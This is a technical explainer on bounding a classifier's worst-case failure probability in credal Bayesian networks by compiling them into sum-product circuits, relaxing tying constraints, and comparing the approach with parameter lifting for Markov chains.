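Compilation takes time and memory at most proportional to n × w × 2^w, where n is the number of logical variables and w is the treewidth of the formula. The treewidth is defined using a graph with a node for each logical variable and an edge between any two variables that occur in the same clause. Nodes are removed one at a time, and after each removal the removed node's remaining neighbours are all connected to one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any node has when it is removed, using the removal order that makes this number smallest.

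If the environment's formula has treewidth w and the classifier's has w′, Wang and colleagues prove that the joint formula has a treewidth of at most

max(w, w′, min(w, w′) + k)

where k is the number of indicators for the classifier's inputs. The proof removes the environment's own variables first. During this stage, a variable may gain connections to all k input indicators, but not to anything else in the classifier's formula, so it never has more than w + k neighbours. The classifier's formula is then all that remains. Starting with the classifier's own variables gives a second bound, and the better of the two is the one above.

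This is a weak assurance for a classifier with many inputs. Sixteen two-valued inputs have 32 indicators, and adding 32 to the exponent multiplies the worst-case bound by more than four billion. With hundreds of inputs, the bound is no reason to expect compilation to finish.

The circuits in the experiments were far smaller than the worst case. The win95pts network models printer faults, and its classifier has 16 inputs. The joint formula has a treewidth of 51, and 2^51 is more than two quadrillion, but the circuit has only 1.2 million edges. Without the classifier it has about 18,000, so adding the classifier made it 68 times larger. In the insurance network, adding a classifier with three inputs reduced the circuit from about 363,000 edges to 167,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to luck with the heuristic that orders the variables. The size is hard to predict without running the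 compiler, and they tested no classifier with more than 16 inputs.

### Parents before children

A circuit compiled this way computes correct probabilities for known parameters, but the upper bound needs more structure. A sum node splits on a network variable if its branches give that variable different values. Wang and colleagues require every sum node to split on a network variable, not on a gate of the classifier. They also require that no sum node for a parent lies below a sum node for its child, though this is necessary only for children whose rows may change. If this second condition holds for all variables, the circuit follows a topological order, in which parents come before their children, and the modeller can use the circuit for any choice of uncertain rows.

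The order in which the compiler's heuristic removes the logical variables enforces both conditions. Variables removed early end up low in the circuit, so the heuristic removes gate variables first, and a child's indicators before those of its parents. At each step, it removes the variable it ranks highest among those these rules allow, which may not be the highest-ranked overall.

In return, the parents' values are already fixed at every sum node. Wijk and colleagues prove this by contradiction. In the treatment example, suppose that two subcircuits pass through a sum node that splits on symptoms, the first with strain s1 and the second with strain s3.

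We can divide each subcircuit into the part below this node and the rest. Because the strain is a parent of symptoms, no node below this node splits on the strain, so the choices in the rest determine the strain. Combining the lower part of the first subcircuit with the rest of the second gives another complete subcircuit, so it must be a valid term of the polynomial. It has strain s3 and the same symptoms as the first subcircuit.

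If symptoms are present, the first subcircuit must contain θ(present|s1) and the new one must contain θ(present|s3). Both parameters must be below the node, because a parameter elsewhere would remain in the product after a switch to the branch where symptoms are absent, and no valid term combines absent symptoms with a parameter for present ones. But the two subcircuits are identical below the node, so each would contain both parameters, which is impossible because a term has only one parameter from each variable's table.

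The order matters because it matches every sum node to a single row of the network. If a circuit split on symptoms before the strain, its first node would cover all three strains, and no single row would describe that node's branches.

The requirement can make the circuit much larger. Wang and colleagues report these sizes for circuits that include a classifier:

| Network | Classifier inputs | Edges without the order | Edges with the order | Increase | Compilation time |
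|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| insurance | 3 | 167,121 | 794,267 | 4.8 times | 0.5 s to 4 s |
| child | 8 | 234,914 | 1,004,786 | 4.3 times | 0.7 s to 1 s |
| win95pts | 16 | 1,210,072 | 52,266,950 | 43 times | 3 s to 77 s |
| hepar2 | 12 | 8,096,874 | 123,108,407 | 15 times | 49 s to 73 s |
| andes | 12 | 24,787,127 | 60,865,146 (partial order) | 2.5 times | 272 s to 778 s |

For the andes network, a full topological order was too demanding, so the circuit follows the order only for the variables that were to be changed. It therefore can't provide bounds for changes to the other variables. For hepar2, a network about liver disease, the reported treewidth fell slightly, from 53 to 51, while the circuit grew to 15 times its size, so treewidth is a poor guide to the computation actually required.

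When a change adds new arrows to the graph, the order must also put the new parents before their children. This requirement increased the insurance circuit to about 1.27 million edges but hardly changed the size of the hepar2 circuit. A network usually has several topological orders, and the choice of order can affect both the tightness of the upper bound and the size of the circuit.

### Moving the rows onto the branches

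An arithmetic circuit stores the entries of a row of a conditional probability table in separate leaves, which may be far apart. This makes it awkward to apply a credal set, which restricts the whole row. Wijk and colleagues therefore convert the circuit into a sum-product network, which has no parameter leaves and stores its probabilities as weights on the branches of its sum nodes.

The algorithm first finds which row belongs to each sum node. A leaf such as θ(present|s3) records that the strain is s3, and every node collects the records of the nodes below it. The proof guarantees that the records collected at a sum node that splits on symptoms contain exactly one strain. The algorithm writes the matching row onto the node's branches and then deletes all the parameter leaves. Each term keeps the same factors, so the polynomial doesn't change.

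This change of notation is not hard. Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues note in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) that a weight on a branch can be replaced with an extra constant leaf. Wijk and colleagues also ensure that each sum node's weights are exactly one row of the Bayesian network's probability tables, which standard compilation doesn't do.

The treatment example shows the result. Take the variables in the order S, R, V, T. The root splits on the strain, and its branches carry the row of S. Following the branch for s3 leads to this part of the network:

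- **Strain s3**, with weight p3, leads to a sum node for the test.
  - **Positive test**, with weight 0.5, leads to a first sum node for symptoms.
    - Symptoms present, with weight v3: treatment.
    - Symptoms absent, with weight 1 − v3: no treatment.
  - **Negative test**, with weight 0.5, leads to a second sum node for symptoms.
    - Symptoms present, with weight v3: no treatment.
    - Symptoms absent, with weight 1 − v3: treatment.

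Along each branch, a product node multiplies the indicator for the chosen value by the subcircuit below it. The circuit does not branch on the decision here, because the rule allows only one output for each combination of test result and symptoms.

The circuit computes the probability of a missed treatment when the indicators for s1, s2 and treatment are set to 0 and all others to 1. With v3 = 0.6, the first symptom node has the value 0.4 and the second has 0.6. The test node averages them to 0.5, and multiplying by a prevalence of 0.1 gives 0.05, as in the hand calculation.

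The decision depends on both the test result and the symptoms, so the s3 branch needs a separate symptom node for each test result. Without the decision function, one symptom node would be enough, because the test result and the symptoms are independent once the strain is known. The two nodes represent the same row, symptoms given s3, so in any real environment they must have the same weights. This requirement is a tying constraint. When every branch is drawn in full like the s3 branch, the treatment network has ten sum nodes for the environment's seven rows, because each of the three symptom rows appears at two nodes.

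## How does the circuit give a guaranteed upper bound?

Once every row has definite weights, the sum-product network computes the failure probability in one upward pass. Finding the maximum failure probability also requires choosing the weights, which the tying constraints make hard. For example, the two symptom nodes on the s3 branch must use the same v3, but different values maximize the misses at each. After a positive test, the rule withholds treatment from patients without symptoms, so misses are most likely when symptoms are rare. After a negative test, it withholds treatment from patients with symptoms, so misses are most likely when symptoms are common.

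The worst v3 for patients also depends on the weights higher up. As in the earlier example with an uncertain test, a low v3 is worst if the test usually detects s3, and a high v3 is worst if it usually doesn't. In a large circuit, the same row can appear at many sum nodes that are far apart, and the choices for all the uncertain rows depend on one another.

### Dropping the tying constraints

Wijk and colleagues describe the credal Bayesian network's family inside the circuit by requiring that the tying constraints hold and that each sum node's weights lie in its row's credal set. They then drop the tying constraints, so each sum node may use any member of its credal set, whatever the other nodes use. This relaxation produces a credal sum-product network, a type of model that Mauá, Cozman and colleagues introduced in *Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2017).

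The relaxed family is larger. In the treatment example, the three symptom rows appear at six nodes with two vertices each, and the root has four vertices, so there are 256 combinations of vertices instead of 32. But the maximum is much easier to find, because the best weights at a node now depend only on the part of the circuit below it.

To see this, suppose we already know the highest value that each child of a node can reach.

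- At a product node, the children share no variables, because the circuit is decomposable. They therefore share no sum nodes either, so they can all reach their highest values at once. The product of those values is the highest value of the node.
- At a sum node, the weights are never negative, so raising a child's value never lowers the node's value. We can set every child to its highest value first and then choose the weights.

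The leaves have fixed values, so we can work upwards from them, and the value at the root is the exact maximum over the relaxed family. This also works when several parts of the circuit share a node. No weight above a shared node is negative, so the node's highest value maximizes every part that uses it. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* proves the corresponding result for a related kind of circuit.

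### The local problem

The only optimisation left is a small one at each sum node. If the children have highest values c1, …, ck and the node's credal set is C, the local problem is

maximise w1c1 + … + wkck, with (w1, …, wk) in C

How to solve it depends on how the modeller has specified the row.

| The row's credal set | Highest value of the sum node |
|---|---|
| One known distribution | The ordinary weighted average of the children |
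| Every distribution | The largest child value |
| A best guess mixed with a share ε of any distribution | (1 − ε) × the best guess's average + ε × the largest child value |
| An interval for each weight | Fill the best children first, as shown below |
| A list of vertices | The largest of the vertices' weighted averages |
| Linear inequalities | The solution of a small linear program |

For example, a sum node might have three children with values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The first weight may lie between 0.1 and 0.5, the second between 0.2 and 0.6, and the third between 0.1 and 0.4. The calculation starts with each weight at its lower limit. These add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to distribute.

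The best child, worth 0.9, can take another 0.4 before it reaches its upper limit of 0.5. The remaining 0.2 goes to the second child, whose weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The third stays at 0.1. The node's highest value is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.67

No other choice gives a higher value, because any change would move weight from a higher-valued child to a lower-valued one. Filling the lowest-valued child first instead gives the node's minimum, 0.42. Running the same upward pass with minima at the sum nodes gives a guaranteed lower bound, for example on the probability of a correct decision.

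A row with a restriction that intervals can't express, such as the earlier comparison between s1 and s2, needs vertices or a linear program. Levray and Belle (2019), in *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, find vertices more practical when a learning algorithm has to solve such problems repeatedly. They note that a credal set for N outcomes can have up to N! vertices, which is 24 for four outcomes but more than 3.6 million for ten. For a row with many values, a linear program or the filling rule for intervals is therefore safer.

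### The algorithm

Wijk and colleagues' method, CUB, takes a credal Bayesian network, a failure event and a topological order of the variables as input and proceeds as follows.

1. Compile the augmented network into an arithmetic circuit that follows the order.
2. Convert the circuit into a sum-product network in which each sum node stands for one row.
3. Give each sum node the credal set of its row, without tying it to other nodes.
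4. Set the indicators to 0 for values that the failure event rules out and to 1 for all others.
5. Work from the leaves to the root. Multiply the children's values at each product node, and solve the local problem at each sum node.
6. Return the value of the root.

If the circuit has size |S| and each local problem takes at most L steps to solve, the last pass takes at most on the order of |S| × L steps. Its running time therefore grows in proportion to the circuit's size, although the number of environments the pass covers can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain rows. The circuit may still be huge, and no choice of credal sets makes it smaller.

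Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on the credal sets. A modeller who narrows an interval after a new study, or asks about a different failure event, only has to repeat the later steps.

### The treatment example

For a missed treatment, the indicators of s1, s2 and "treatment" are 0. With the order S, R, V, T, the pass along the s3 branch starts at the two symptom nodes.

The first, after a positive test, has the value 1 − v3. It uses the lowest v3 in the credal set, 0.4, which gives 0.6. The second, after a negative test, has the value v3 and uses the highest v3, 0.8.

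The row of the test is exact, so the test node has no choice to make and averages the two values:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7

At the root, the branches for s1 and s2 have value 0, so the result is highest when s3 gets its maximum weight of 0.1. This gives a bound of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The bound exceeds the exact maximum of 0.05 because the two symptom nodes use different values for the same row.

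A hospital that accepts missed treatments in up to 8% of patients can rely on this result, provided that the true rows lie in their credal sets. The rule also meets a limit of 6%, but this bound is too loose to prove it, so the analyst would need a tighter method.

The same circuit, extended with the error node introduced earlier, bounds the probability of any wrong decision. All three branches now contribute, so the choice at the root is less obvious. A patient with s1 tests positive with probability 0.95 and then gets unneeded treatment if symptoms are present, which has probability at most 0.3. After a negative test, the patient gets unneeded treatment if symptoms are absent, which has probability at most 0.9. The s1 branch therefore has the value 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33, and the s2 branch has the same value by symmetry. The s3 branch has the value 0.7, as before.

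Of the root's four vertices, the two without s3 give 0.33, and the two with s3 at its limit give 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.367. The larger value, 0.367, is the upper bound on the total error, and the exact maximum is 0.338.

### Why the bound always holds

The proof takes any environment in the credal Bayesian network and finds a member of the relaxed family with the same failure probability.

Let Θ be such an environment. It has one distribution for each row, which we copy onto every sum node that stands for that row. The relaxed family requires only that each node's weights lie in its row's credal set. Θ's distributions come from these sets, so the copied weights belong to the relaxed family. The sum-product network has the same polynomial as the Bayesian network, so with these weights the root has the value P(e), the probability of the failure event under Θ.

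The maximum over the relaxed family is therefore at least as high as P(e). Since Θ could be any environment in the credal Bayesian network, this applies to the worst one too:

CUB's result ≥ MARmax(e)

This argument doesn't require the credal sets to be convex or to have finitely many vertices, but no local problem can return a value below its true maximum. If a numerical solver stops early at weights that are allowed but not optimal, the final number could be too small to be an upper bound. Overestimating a local maximum keeps the bound valid, because raising a node's value can't lower the root's value.

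A modeller can use this to simplify a difficult credal set. For example, they can replace the set in which s1 is at least as common as s2 with the wider intervals given earlier, and solve the local problem by filling. The bound may be looser, but it remains valid.

### When each row is either known or free

Wang and colleagues had published an upper-bounding algorithm a year earlier for interventions on a chosen set of variables. All rows of the chosen variables are completely free, and all other rows are known. Their algorithm works on the arithmetic circuit, where the entries of the rows are still separate leaves. It changes the ordinary upward pass in two ways:

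- Every leaf that holds an entry of a free row gets the value 1.
- Every sum node that splits on one of the chosen variables takes the largest of its children's values instead of their sum.

This is what CUB does when each credal set contains either one distribution or all of them. If the set contains one distribution, the local problem is a weighted sum, and if it contains all of them, the best choice puts all the weight on the best child. Wijk and colleagues confirmed that the two algorithms give the same results for such interventions on the liver-disease network.

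For example, suppose the treatment network's test is free and all its other rows stay at their central values, with s3 at 0.1. On the s3 branch, the symptom nodes have value 0.4 after a positive test and 0.6 after a negative one. The test node takes the larger value, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which matches the exact maximum found earlier for a free test.

The algorithm resembles a standard one for finding the most probable values of variables, which also replaces sums with maxima but keeps the rows' entries. On the same branch, the standard algorithm would compare 0.5 × 0.4 with 0.5 × 0.6 and multiply the larger by 0.1 to get 0.03, the share of patients who have s3, test negative and go untreated. That figure is for the most likely test result with the existing machine, so the leaves are set to 1 instead to account for the worst possible machine.

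Wang and colleagues use a small insurance example to show that plausible shortcuts can miss the worst case. The company offers a low premium to drivers who have taken a driving class and are either young with a budget car or older with a luxury car. The failure event is an accident by a driver with a low premium, and the company wants its probability to stay below 0.1. Customers may change which cars they buy and whether they take the class.

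| Method | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Adding up first-order estimates for separate changes | 0.086 |
| Forcing the same car or class choice on every driver | 0.0635 |
| Exact worst case | 0.126 |

With either shortcut, the company would accept a rule that fails its requirement. The first ignores how the two changes reinforce each other, and the second can't represent young drivers buying budget cars while older drivers buy luxury ones. In a circuit that splits on age and appetite for risk before class and car, the pass with maxima finds this combination and returns 0.126. For each kind of driver, only the class and the matching car lead to a low premium, so the nodes never need conflicting values for the same row.

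The original proof of this algorithm is much longer than the one for CUB. Wang and colleagues work through the sum nodes from the bottom of the circuit up. At each node with a maximum, they show how to alter any intervention, without lowering the failure probability, so that all its non-zero terms through that node use the same branch. They call it "quite surprising" that a single pass can bound such a large set of interventions. The later proof makes this less surprising, because the pass solves an easier problem over a larger family.

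### Added causal links

The relaxation also covers some changes to the graph. Suppose patients with s3 who test positive start paying more attention to their bodies and report more symptoms. The environment then has an arrow from R to V, and the row of symptom probabilities given s3 splits into two rows, one for each test result.

The circuit already has a separate symptom node for each test result, and the relaxation lets these nodes have different weights. The circuit therefore doesn't need to be recompiled for the changed environment, and the bound of 0.07 still holds as long as the frequency of symptoms stays between 0.4 and 0.8 for both test results.

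In general, a bound computed with one topological order still holds if we add arrows from earlier variables to later ones, as long as each new row lies in the credal set of the old row it replaces. As before, we prove this by copying into each sum node the new row that matches the values of the earlier variables. If several settings of these variables share a node, more than one new row may match, but the node's highest value is still an upper bound for all of them because the best weights below it are the same for each setting.

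The condition on the credal sets does not restrict free rows, because any new row is allowed. The 2021 algorithm could therefore give guarantees for structural interventions, including those in the insurance case study. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that outputs positive if either of two variables, X and W, is true. The intervention adds an arrow from X to W and leaves W's new rows free. When the pass reaches a node for W, the circuit has already fixed X, so the maximum can make W the opposite of X. The resulting bound on false positives is 0.4, the exact worst case.

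This has three limits. First, a new arrow must agree with the circuit's order. If the circuit splits on the test before the symptoms, it gives no general guarantee once the test result depends on the symptoms, and the modeller would have to compile a circuit with the symptoms first. Second, the graph must remain free of loops. Third, a new arrow into a variable with known rows has no effect in this analysis, because the new rows must all equal the old one. If doctors start to use a different test for patients with symptoms, the known rows no longer describe the test's behaviour, and the modeller has to widen them before computing a bound.

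### Where the idea comes from

The upward pass was in use before it was applied to Bayesian networks. According to Levray and Belle, Mauá and colleagues developed credal sum-product networks mainly to test how robust a learned classifier is. They started with a sum-product network fitted to data and let each node's weights vary by mixing in a share ε of other distributions. If the fitted weights of the earlier three-child node were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its value would be 0.53. With ε = 0.1, it could rise to 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.567.

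Levray and Belle use the same kind of model for incomplete data. Their learning algorithm groups similar records into clusters and derives the weights of a sum node from the clusters' sizes. A record with missing values may fit several clusters, so the algorithm lets it belong to more than one.

*Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* applies the idea to circuits that also enforce logical rules, so that impossible combinations always have probability 0. Its main example uses 100 images of four pixels each, which may show only lines and points. Two white pixels appear at the top in 31 of the images, and 12 of those 31 are one particular image. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 1, the weight for two white pixels at the top lies between 31/101 and 32/101, and the weight for the particular image within that group lies between 12/32 and 13/32. Multiplying the lower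 limits gives about 0.115 as the image's lowest probability, and multiplying the upper limits gives about 0.129 as its highest.

These results are exact for the probability of an event because each node in both kinds of model has its own credal set, so there are no tying constraints to drop. But in a credal Bayesian network, the two symptom nodes describe the same biological fact, and ignoring this turns the exact answer into an upper bound.

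Conditional probabilities are harder to bound, even without tying constraints. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* computes their bounds by testing one threshold after another, with a similar upward pass for each. These tests involve the kind of subtraction described earlier, so the algorithm may use a shared node's highest value in one part of the circuit and its lowest in another at the same time. This can make the interval too wide, but never too narrow. An analyst bounding the share of treated patients who didn't need treatment would face this problem in addition to the looseness from the relaxation.

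## How far above the true worst case can the bound lie?

The circuit gives an upper bound of 0.07 for a missed treatment, but the exact maximum is 0.05. We can explain the extra 0.02 by imagining an opponent who wants to maximize missed treatments and may pick any probabilities the credal sets allow.

In the credal Bayesian network, the opponent must pick one symptom rate for all patients with the severe strain, s3. The rule then misses half of these patients whatever the rate, as the exact calculation showed.

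In the relaxed family, the opponent can pick the rate after seeing the test result. Choosing 0.4 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one raises the share of missed patients from 50% to 70%. With s3 at a prevalence of 0.1, the increase is from 0.05 to 0.07.

### A network for which the bound is exact

Wijk and colleagues show that this holds for every network. They define a structural enrichment of a credal Bayesian network as the same network with extra arrows, where each new row keeps the credal set of the old row it replaces. The maximal enrichment for a given order has an arrow from every variable to every later one. With the order S, R, V, T, the treatment network gains an arrow from the test R to the symptoms V, so the symptom rate for s3 may differ between the two test results.

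The previous section explained why the bound holds for environments with added arrows of this kind. The theorem goes further and says that one of them reaches it:

CUB's result = MARmax(e) in the maximal enrichment for the circuit's order

The proof rewrites the sum-product network as a tree that computes the same polynomial. Wherever a sum node lies below a product node, the distributive law moves the product inside the sum, as when a × (b + c) becomes ab + ac. Repeating this step, starting with the earliest variable, produces a tree that splits on each variable in turn and has products only at the bottom.

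A sum node that several parts of the circuit share becomes several copies in the tree. Letting these copies use different weights doesn't raise the maximum. The expansion multiplies all the children of a copy by one common factor, so the same weights are best for every copy. For example, the children's highest values might be 0.2 and 0.6 in one copy and 0.1 and 0.3 in another.

The path from the root of the tree to a sum node fixes the values of all earlier variables, so the node's weights form a row for its variable given all those values. These weights only have to lie in the original row's credal set. The enriched network allows the same choices, so the two maxima are equal.

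The bound therefore depends on the order but not on other details of the circuit. If a compiler finds a smaller circuit for the same order, the computation gets faster and the bound stays the same.

The theorem also affects how an analyst should read the bound of 0.07, which is loose only if the test result can't affect the symptoms. Suppose a hospital gives everyone who tests positive a drug that relieves symptoms before a doctor examines them. The symptom rate can then be lower after a positive test. If it stays between 0.4 and 0.8 for both test results, 0.07 is the true worst case, and a guarantee of 0.05 would be wrong.

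### Changing the order

The treatment network has one other topological order, S, V, R, T. Under this order, the s3 branch has a single symptom node, with a test node below each of its two branches. The rule misses the patient after a negative test if symptoms are present and after a positive test if they are absent, and each of these results has probability 0.5. The symptom node's value is therefore 0.5 whatever weights it uses, and the bound is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the exact maximum.

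In this order, the enrichment adds an arrow from symptoms to the test. The test's rows are exact, so the new rows must equal the old ones and the opponent gains nothing. The same order also removes the gap for the other failure events:

| Failure event | Bound with S, R, V, T | Bound with S, V, R, T | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unneeded treatment | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
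| Any wrong decision | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.338 |

With the order S, R, V, T, adding separate bounds for the two kinds of error gives 0.07 + 0.33 = 0.40. Using the error node instead lowers the bound to 0.367, and using the better order as well lowers it to the true worst case.

Because the bound depends on the topological order used, a variant of Wijk and colleagues' method called CUBmax computes it for 30 different orders and keeps the lowest. This is valid because each result is an upper bound. Each order needs its own circuit, so the extra computation is mostly compilation. Thirty can be a tiny fraction of the possible orders, since a network with one cause and ten separate effects has 10!, or more than 3.6 million.

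The lowest bound also covers fewer environments. The bound of 0.05 from the order S, V, R, T doesn't hold for the hospital that relieves symptoms after a positive test, because that order has no arrow from the test to the symptoms. The theorem implies that an analyst who suspects a particular kind of feedback should choose an order that allows for it, even if another order gives a lower bound.

### When no order removes the gap

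The better order works in the treatment example because the test's rows are exact. In the earlier variant, the test detects s3 with a probability r between 0.3 and 0.8, and the symptom rate v is between 0.4 and 0.8. The exact maximum for a missed treatment is then 0.062, at r = 0.3 and v = 0.8.

With the order S, R, V, T, the opponent sees the test result before choosing v. The probability of a miss is at most 0.6 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one, so the opponent makes negative tests as common as possible. The bound is 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.074.

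With the order S, V, R, T, the opponent sees the symptoms before choosing r. A miss has probability at most 0.7 with symptoms and 0.8 without, so the opponent makes symptoms as rare as possible. The bound is 0.1 × (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.076. The only other order gives 0.074, so CUBmax would return 0.074.

In principle, the gap can be almost 1, the largest possible gap between two probabilities. The two unconnected coins from before, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, show different faces with probability at most 0.625. In the relaxed family, the opponent can choose the second coin's bias after seeing how the first lands, which raises this maximum to 0.75 whichever coin comes first. Now take 1,000 such pairs, and let the failure event be that at least 700 of them show different faces.

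In the true family, the expected number of differing pairs is at most 625, and the failure probability is below 0.0001 by Hoeffding's inequality. In the relaxed family, the expected number can be 750, and the failure probability can exceed 0.99. This holds for every order, because one coin in each pair always comes after the other. The example is artificial, but it rules out any useful general limit on the gap, so the analyst needs evidence about the particular network, which a lower bound can provide.

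### A lower bound from the relaxed solution

The upward pass produces a number and records which weights the opponent chose at each sum node. These choices point to bad environments in the original family. Wijk and colleagues use these choices in a search called CLB.

In the relaxed solution, one row of the Bayesian network may have several versions, one for each setting of the added parents. CLB picks one version of each row and uses it everywhere. The result is a member of the credal Bayesian network, so its failure probability is a lower bound on the maximum. CLB then tries switching one row at a time to another version and keeps every switch that raises the failure probability. It stops when no switch helps or when the lower bound reaches the upper bound.

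For the total error in the treatment example, with the order S, R, V, T, a worst choice at the root puts probability 0.9 on the mild strain s1 and 0.1 on s3. The relaxed solution uses a symptom rate for s1 of 0.3 after a positive test and 0.1 after a negative one. If CLB starts with 0.1, the total error is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.176. Switching to 0.3 raises it to 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.338, and no other switch raises it further.

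The analyst now knows that the maximum lies between 0.338 and 0.367. Computing the upper bound again with the order S, V, R, T gives 0.338. This equals the lower bound, so the maximum is exactly 0.338, and the analyst doesn't need to check the 32 vertex combinations.

Wang and colleagues' search, described earlier, doesn't need the relaxed solution. It covers every distribution a free row could have, whereas CLB covers only the versions in the relaxed solution. Every move raises the failure probability, and the search needs to try only the finitely many vertices of each free row. It therefore always ends, though it could take exponentially many steps in the worst case. An analyst can stop it at any time and still have a valid lower bound.

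### Why the two bounds may never meet

For a given order, CLB can reach the upper bound only if the enriched network and the original have the same maximum. For a missed treatment with the order S, R, V, T, the lower bound is 0.05 and the upper bound is 0.07. Further search cannot raise the lower bound because 0.05 is the true maximum.

The search can also stop too early. In the example with the uncertain test and the order S, V, R, T, the relaxed solution contains only one symptom rate for s3, 0.4. CLB can therefore try r = 0.3 and r = 0.8 but never v = 0.8, and it ends at 0.056 instead of 0.062. This is the local maximum described earlier, so continuing with Wang and colleagues' search wouldn't help. With the order S, R, V, T, the relaxed solution has r = 0.3 and both extreme symptom rates, so CLB finds the true maximum of 0.062.

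An analyst can't tell from 0.056 and 0.076 alone how much of the gap comes from each bound. Running both methods with several orders may tighten both bounds. In this example it narrows the range to 0.062–0.074, but more orders can't narrow it further.

### The same problem in interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges instead of numbers, and it has a weakness called the dependency problem. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1.

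The share of s3 patients whom the treatment rule misses is 0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v, with v between 0.4 and 0.8. This simplifies to 0.5, but interval arithmetic on the unsimplified expression gives a range from 0.3 to 0.7. Changing the circuit's order from S, R, V, T to S, V, R, T has the same effect as simplifying the expression first.

CUB avoids part of the problem because it treats each row as a unit, requiring the weights at each sum node to add up to 1. Plain interval arithmetic would give v + (1 − v) an upper bound of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. CUB ignores only the dependencies between different nodes. Similarly, in weighted model counting with interval weights, treating every weight separately is simpler but gives wider results than keeping the weights of a row together.

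### Parameter lifting for Markov chains

Researchers who verify Markov chains have used the same relaxation for longer and developed ways to tighten it. A Markov chain moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. In a parametric Markov chain, some of these probabilities depend on unknown parameters, and several states may share a parameter.

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method called parameter lifting. In one of its examples, a biased coin lands heads with probability x, so the probability of heads followed by tails is x(1 − x). If x lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the true maximum is 0.25, at x = 0.5. Parameter lifting gives each toss its own copy of x. It sets the first copy to 0.6 and the second to 0.3, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

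As in a circuit, the bound is valid because giving all copies the same value recovers the original chain. Quatmann and colleagues prove that, after the relaxation, there is a worst case in which every copy is at one end of its range. They can therefore replace each uncertain step with a choice between extreme values and solve the resulting model with standard software.

In the original coin example, the worst value of x is in the middle of its range, which is possible because a path through a Markov chain can use the same parameter twice. This can't happen with the rows of a credal Bayesian network, because no term of the network polynomial uses the same row twice.

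### Splitting the ranges

If a bound from parameter lifting is too high to prove a limit, the method divides the parameter ranges into smaller regions and checks each one. The copies of a parameter can differ less in a small region, so the bounds there are tighter. The limit holds over the full ranges if it holds in every region.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a chain that reaches a target with probability p(1 − p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175, but the relaxed bound is 0.294, too high to prove a limit of 0.2. Splitting the range of p at 0.4 lowers the bound to 0.196 in the lower part, which proves the limit there. The bound in the upper part is 0.252, so that part needs further splitting. The full proof takes at least six checks.

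The number of regions can grow quickly with the number of parameters. Quatmann and colleagues tested a model of a semi-autonomous vehicle with 379 states. The method needed 162 regions and less than a second with two parameters, but 621,175 regions and about 15 minutes with four. They aimed to classify at least 95% of the parameter space as safe or unsafe, which can take far more regions than proving a single limit.

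Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, use parameter lifting to find a small change to selected table entries that makes a Bayesian network meet a requirement. They convert the network into a Markov chain that sets one variable at a time in a topological order. In their example, a person with two positive COVID-19 tests is uninfected with probability 0.011, but the requirement allows at most 0.009. Raising one detection probability from 0.72 to about 0.92 and another from 0.95 to about 0.97 lowers the probability of being uninfected to 0.0088.

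Their method splits regions that are not clearly acceptable or unacceptable until a chosen share of the parameter space has been classified as one or the other. They report that this is feasible for networks of 100 variables with up to eight parameters. A credal Bayesian network learned from data can have hundreds of uncertain rows, so splitting all of them would be infeasible.

### Changing the model before relaxing it

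Heck and colleagues argue that the main problem is the coarse relaxation. To reduce it, they first apply a "big-step" transformation, which merges consecutive steps of the chain that use the same parameter. In the example above, it combines the two steps that use p into one with probability p(1 − p), whose maximum is 0.25. A single check then proves the limit of 0.2. The older method could not solve some of their test models with up to 100 parameters, but these took only seconds after the transformation.

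The transformation can also move an uncertain choice ahead of a random event. In one example, a commuter takes the bike with an unknown probability and otherwise takes the bus, which is late 60% of the time. Whether the bike is on time depends on the wind. If the wind comes before the choice in the model, the relaxation lets the commuter choose after seeing the wind, and the lower bound on the probability of arriving on time is 0.2. If the choice comes first, the bound is 0.4, which is the true worst case. Moving the symptoms ahead of the test in the treatment network tightens the bound in the same way.

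The transformation never swaps two uncertain parameters, because neither order is always better. Heck and colleagues give an example with one parameter between 0.1 and 0.5 and another between 0.6 and 0.7. One order gives a result between 0.33 and 0.55, and the other gives one between 0.22 and 0.66. Exchanging the parameters' ranges also exchanges the two orders' results. Heck and colleagues leave combining the results of several transformed models to future work. For credal Bayesian networks, CUBmax already does this with upper bounds.

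These numbers match the probability that two independent binary variables agree, which is also when the treatment rule calls for treatment. The exact range is 0.34 to 0.5. Starting with the parameter that has the wider range gives the tighter result, as it does for the uncertain test. This suggests putting variables with wide credal sets as early as the arrows allow, but a few small examples can't show that this helps in general.

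### Which refinements could work for CUB?

Wijk and colleagues suggest restoring some of the tying constraints and expect a trade-off between accuracy and computation. For example, tying the two symptom nodes for s3 would give the exact answer of 0.05, but the two nodes would no longer be separate local problems. Restoring all the constraints would bring back the original problem. They don't say which constraints to restore first. The relaxed solution can help with this choice, because a row with the same weights at all its nodes already satisfies its constraint.

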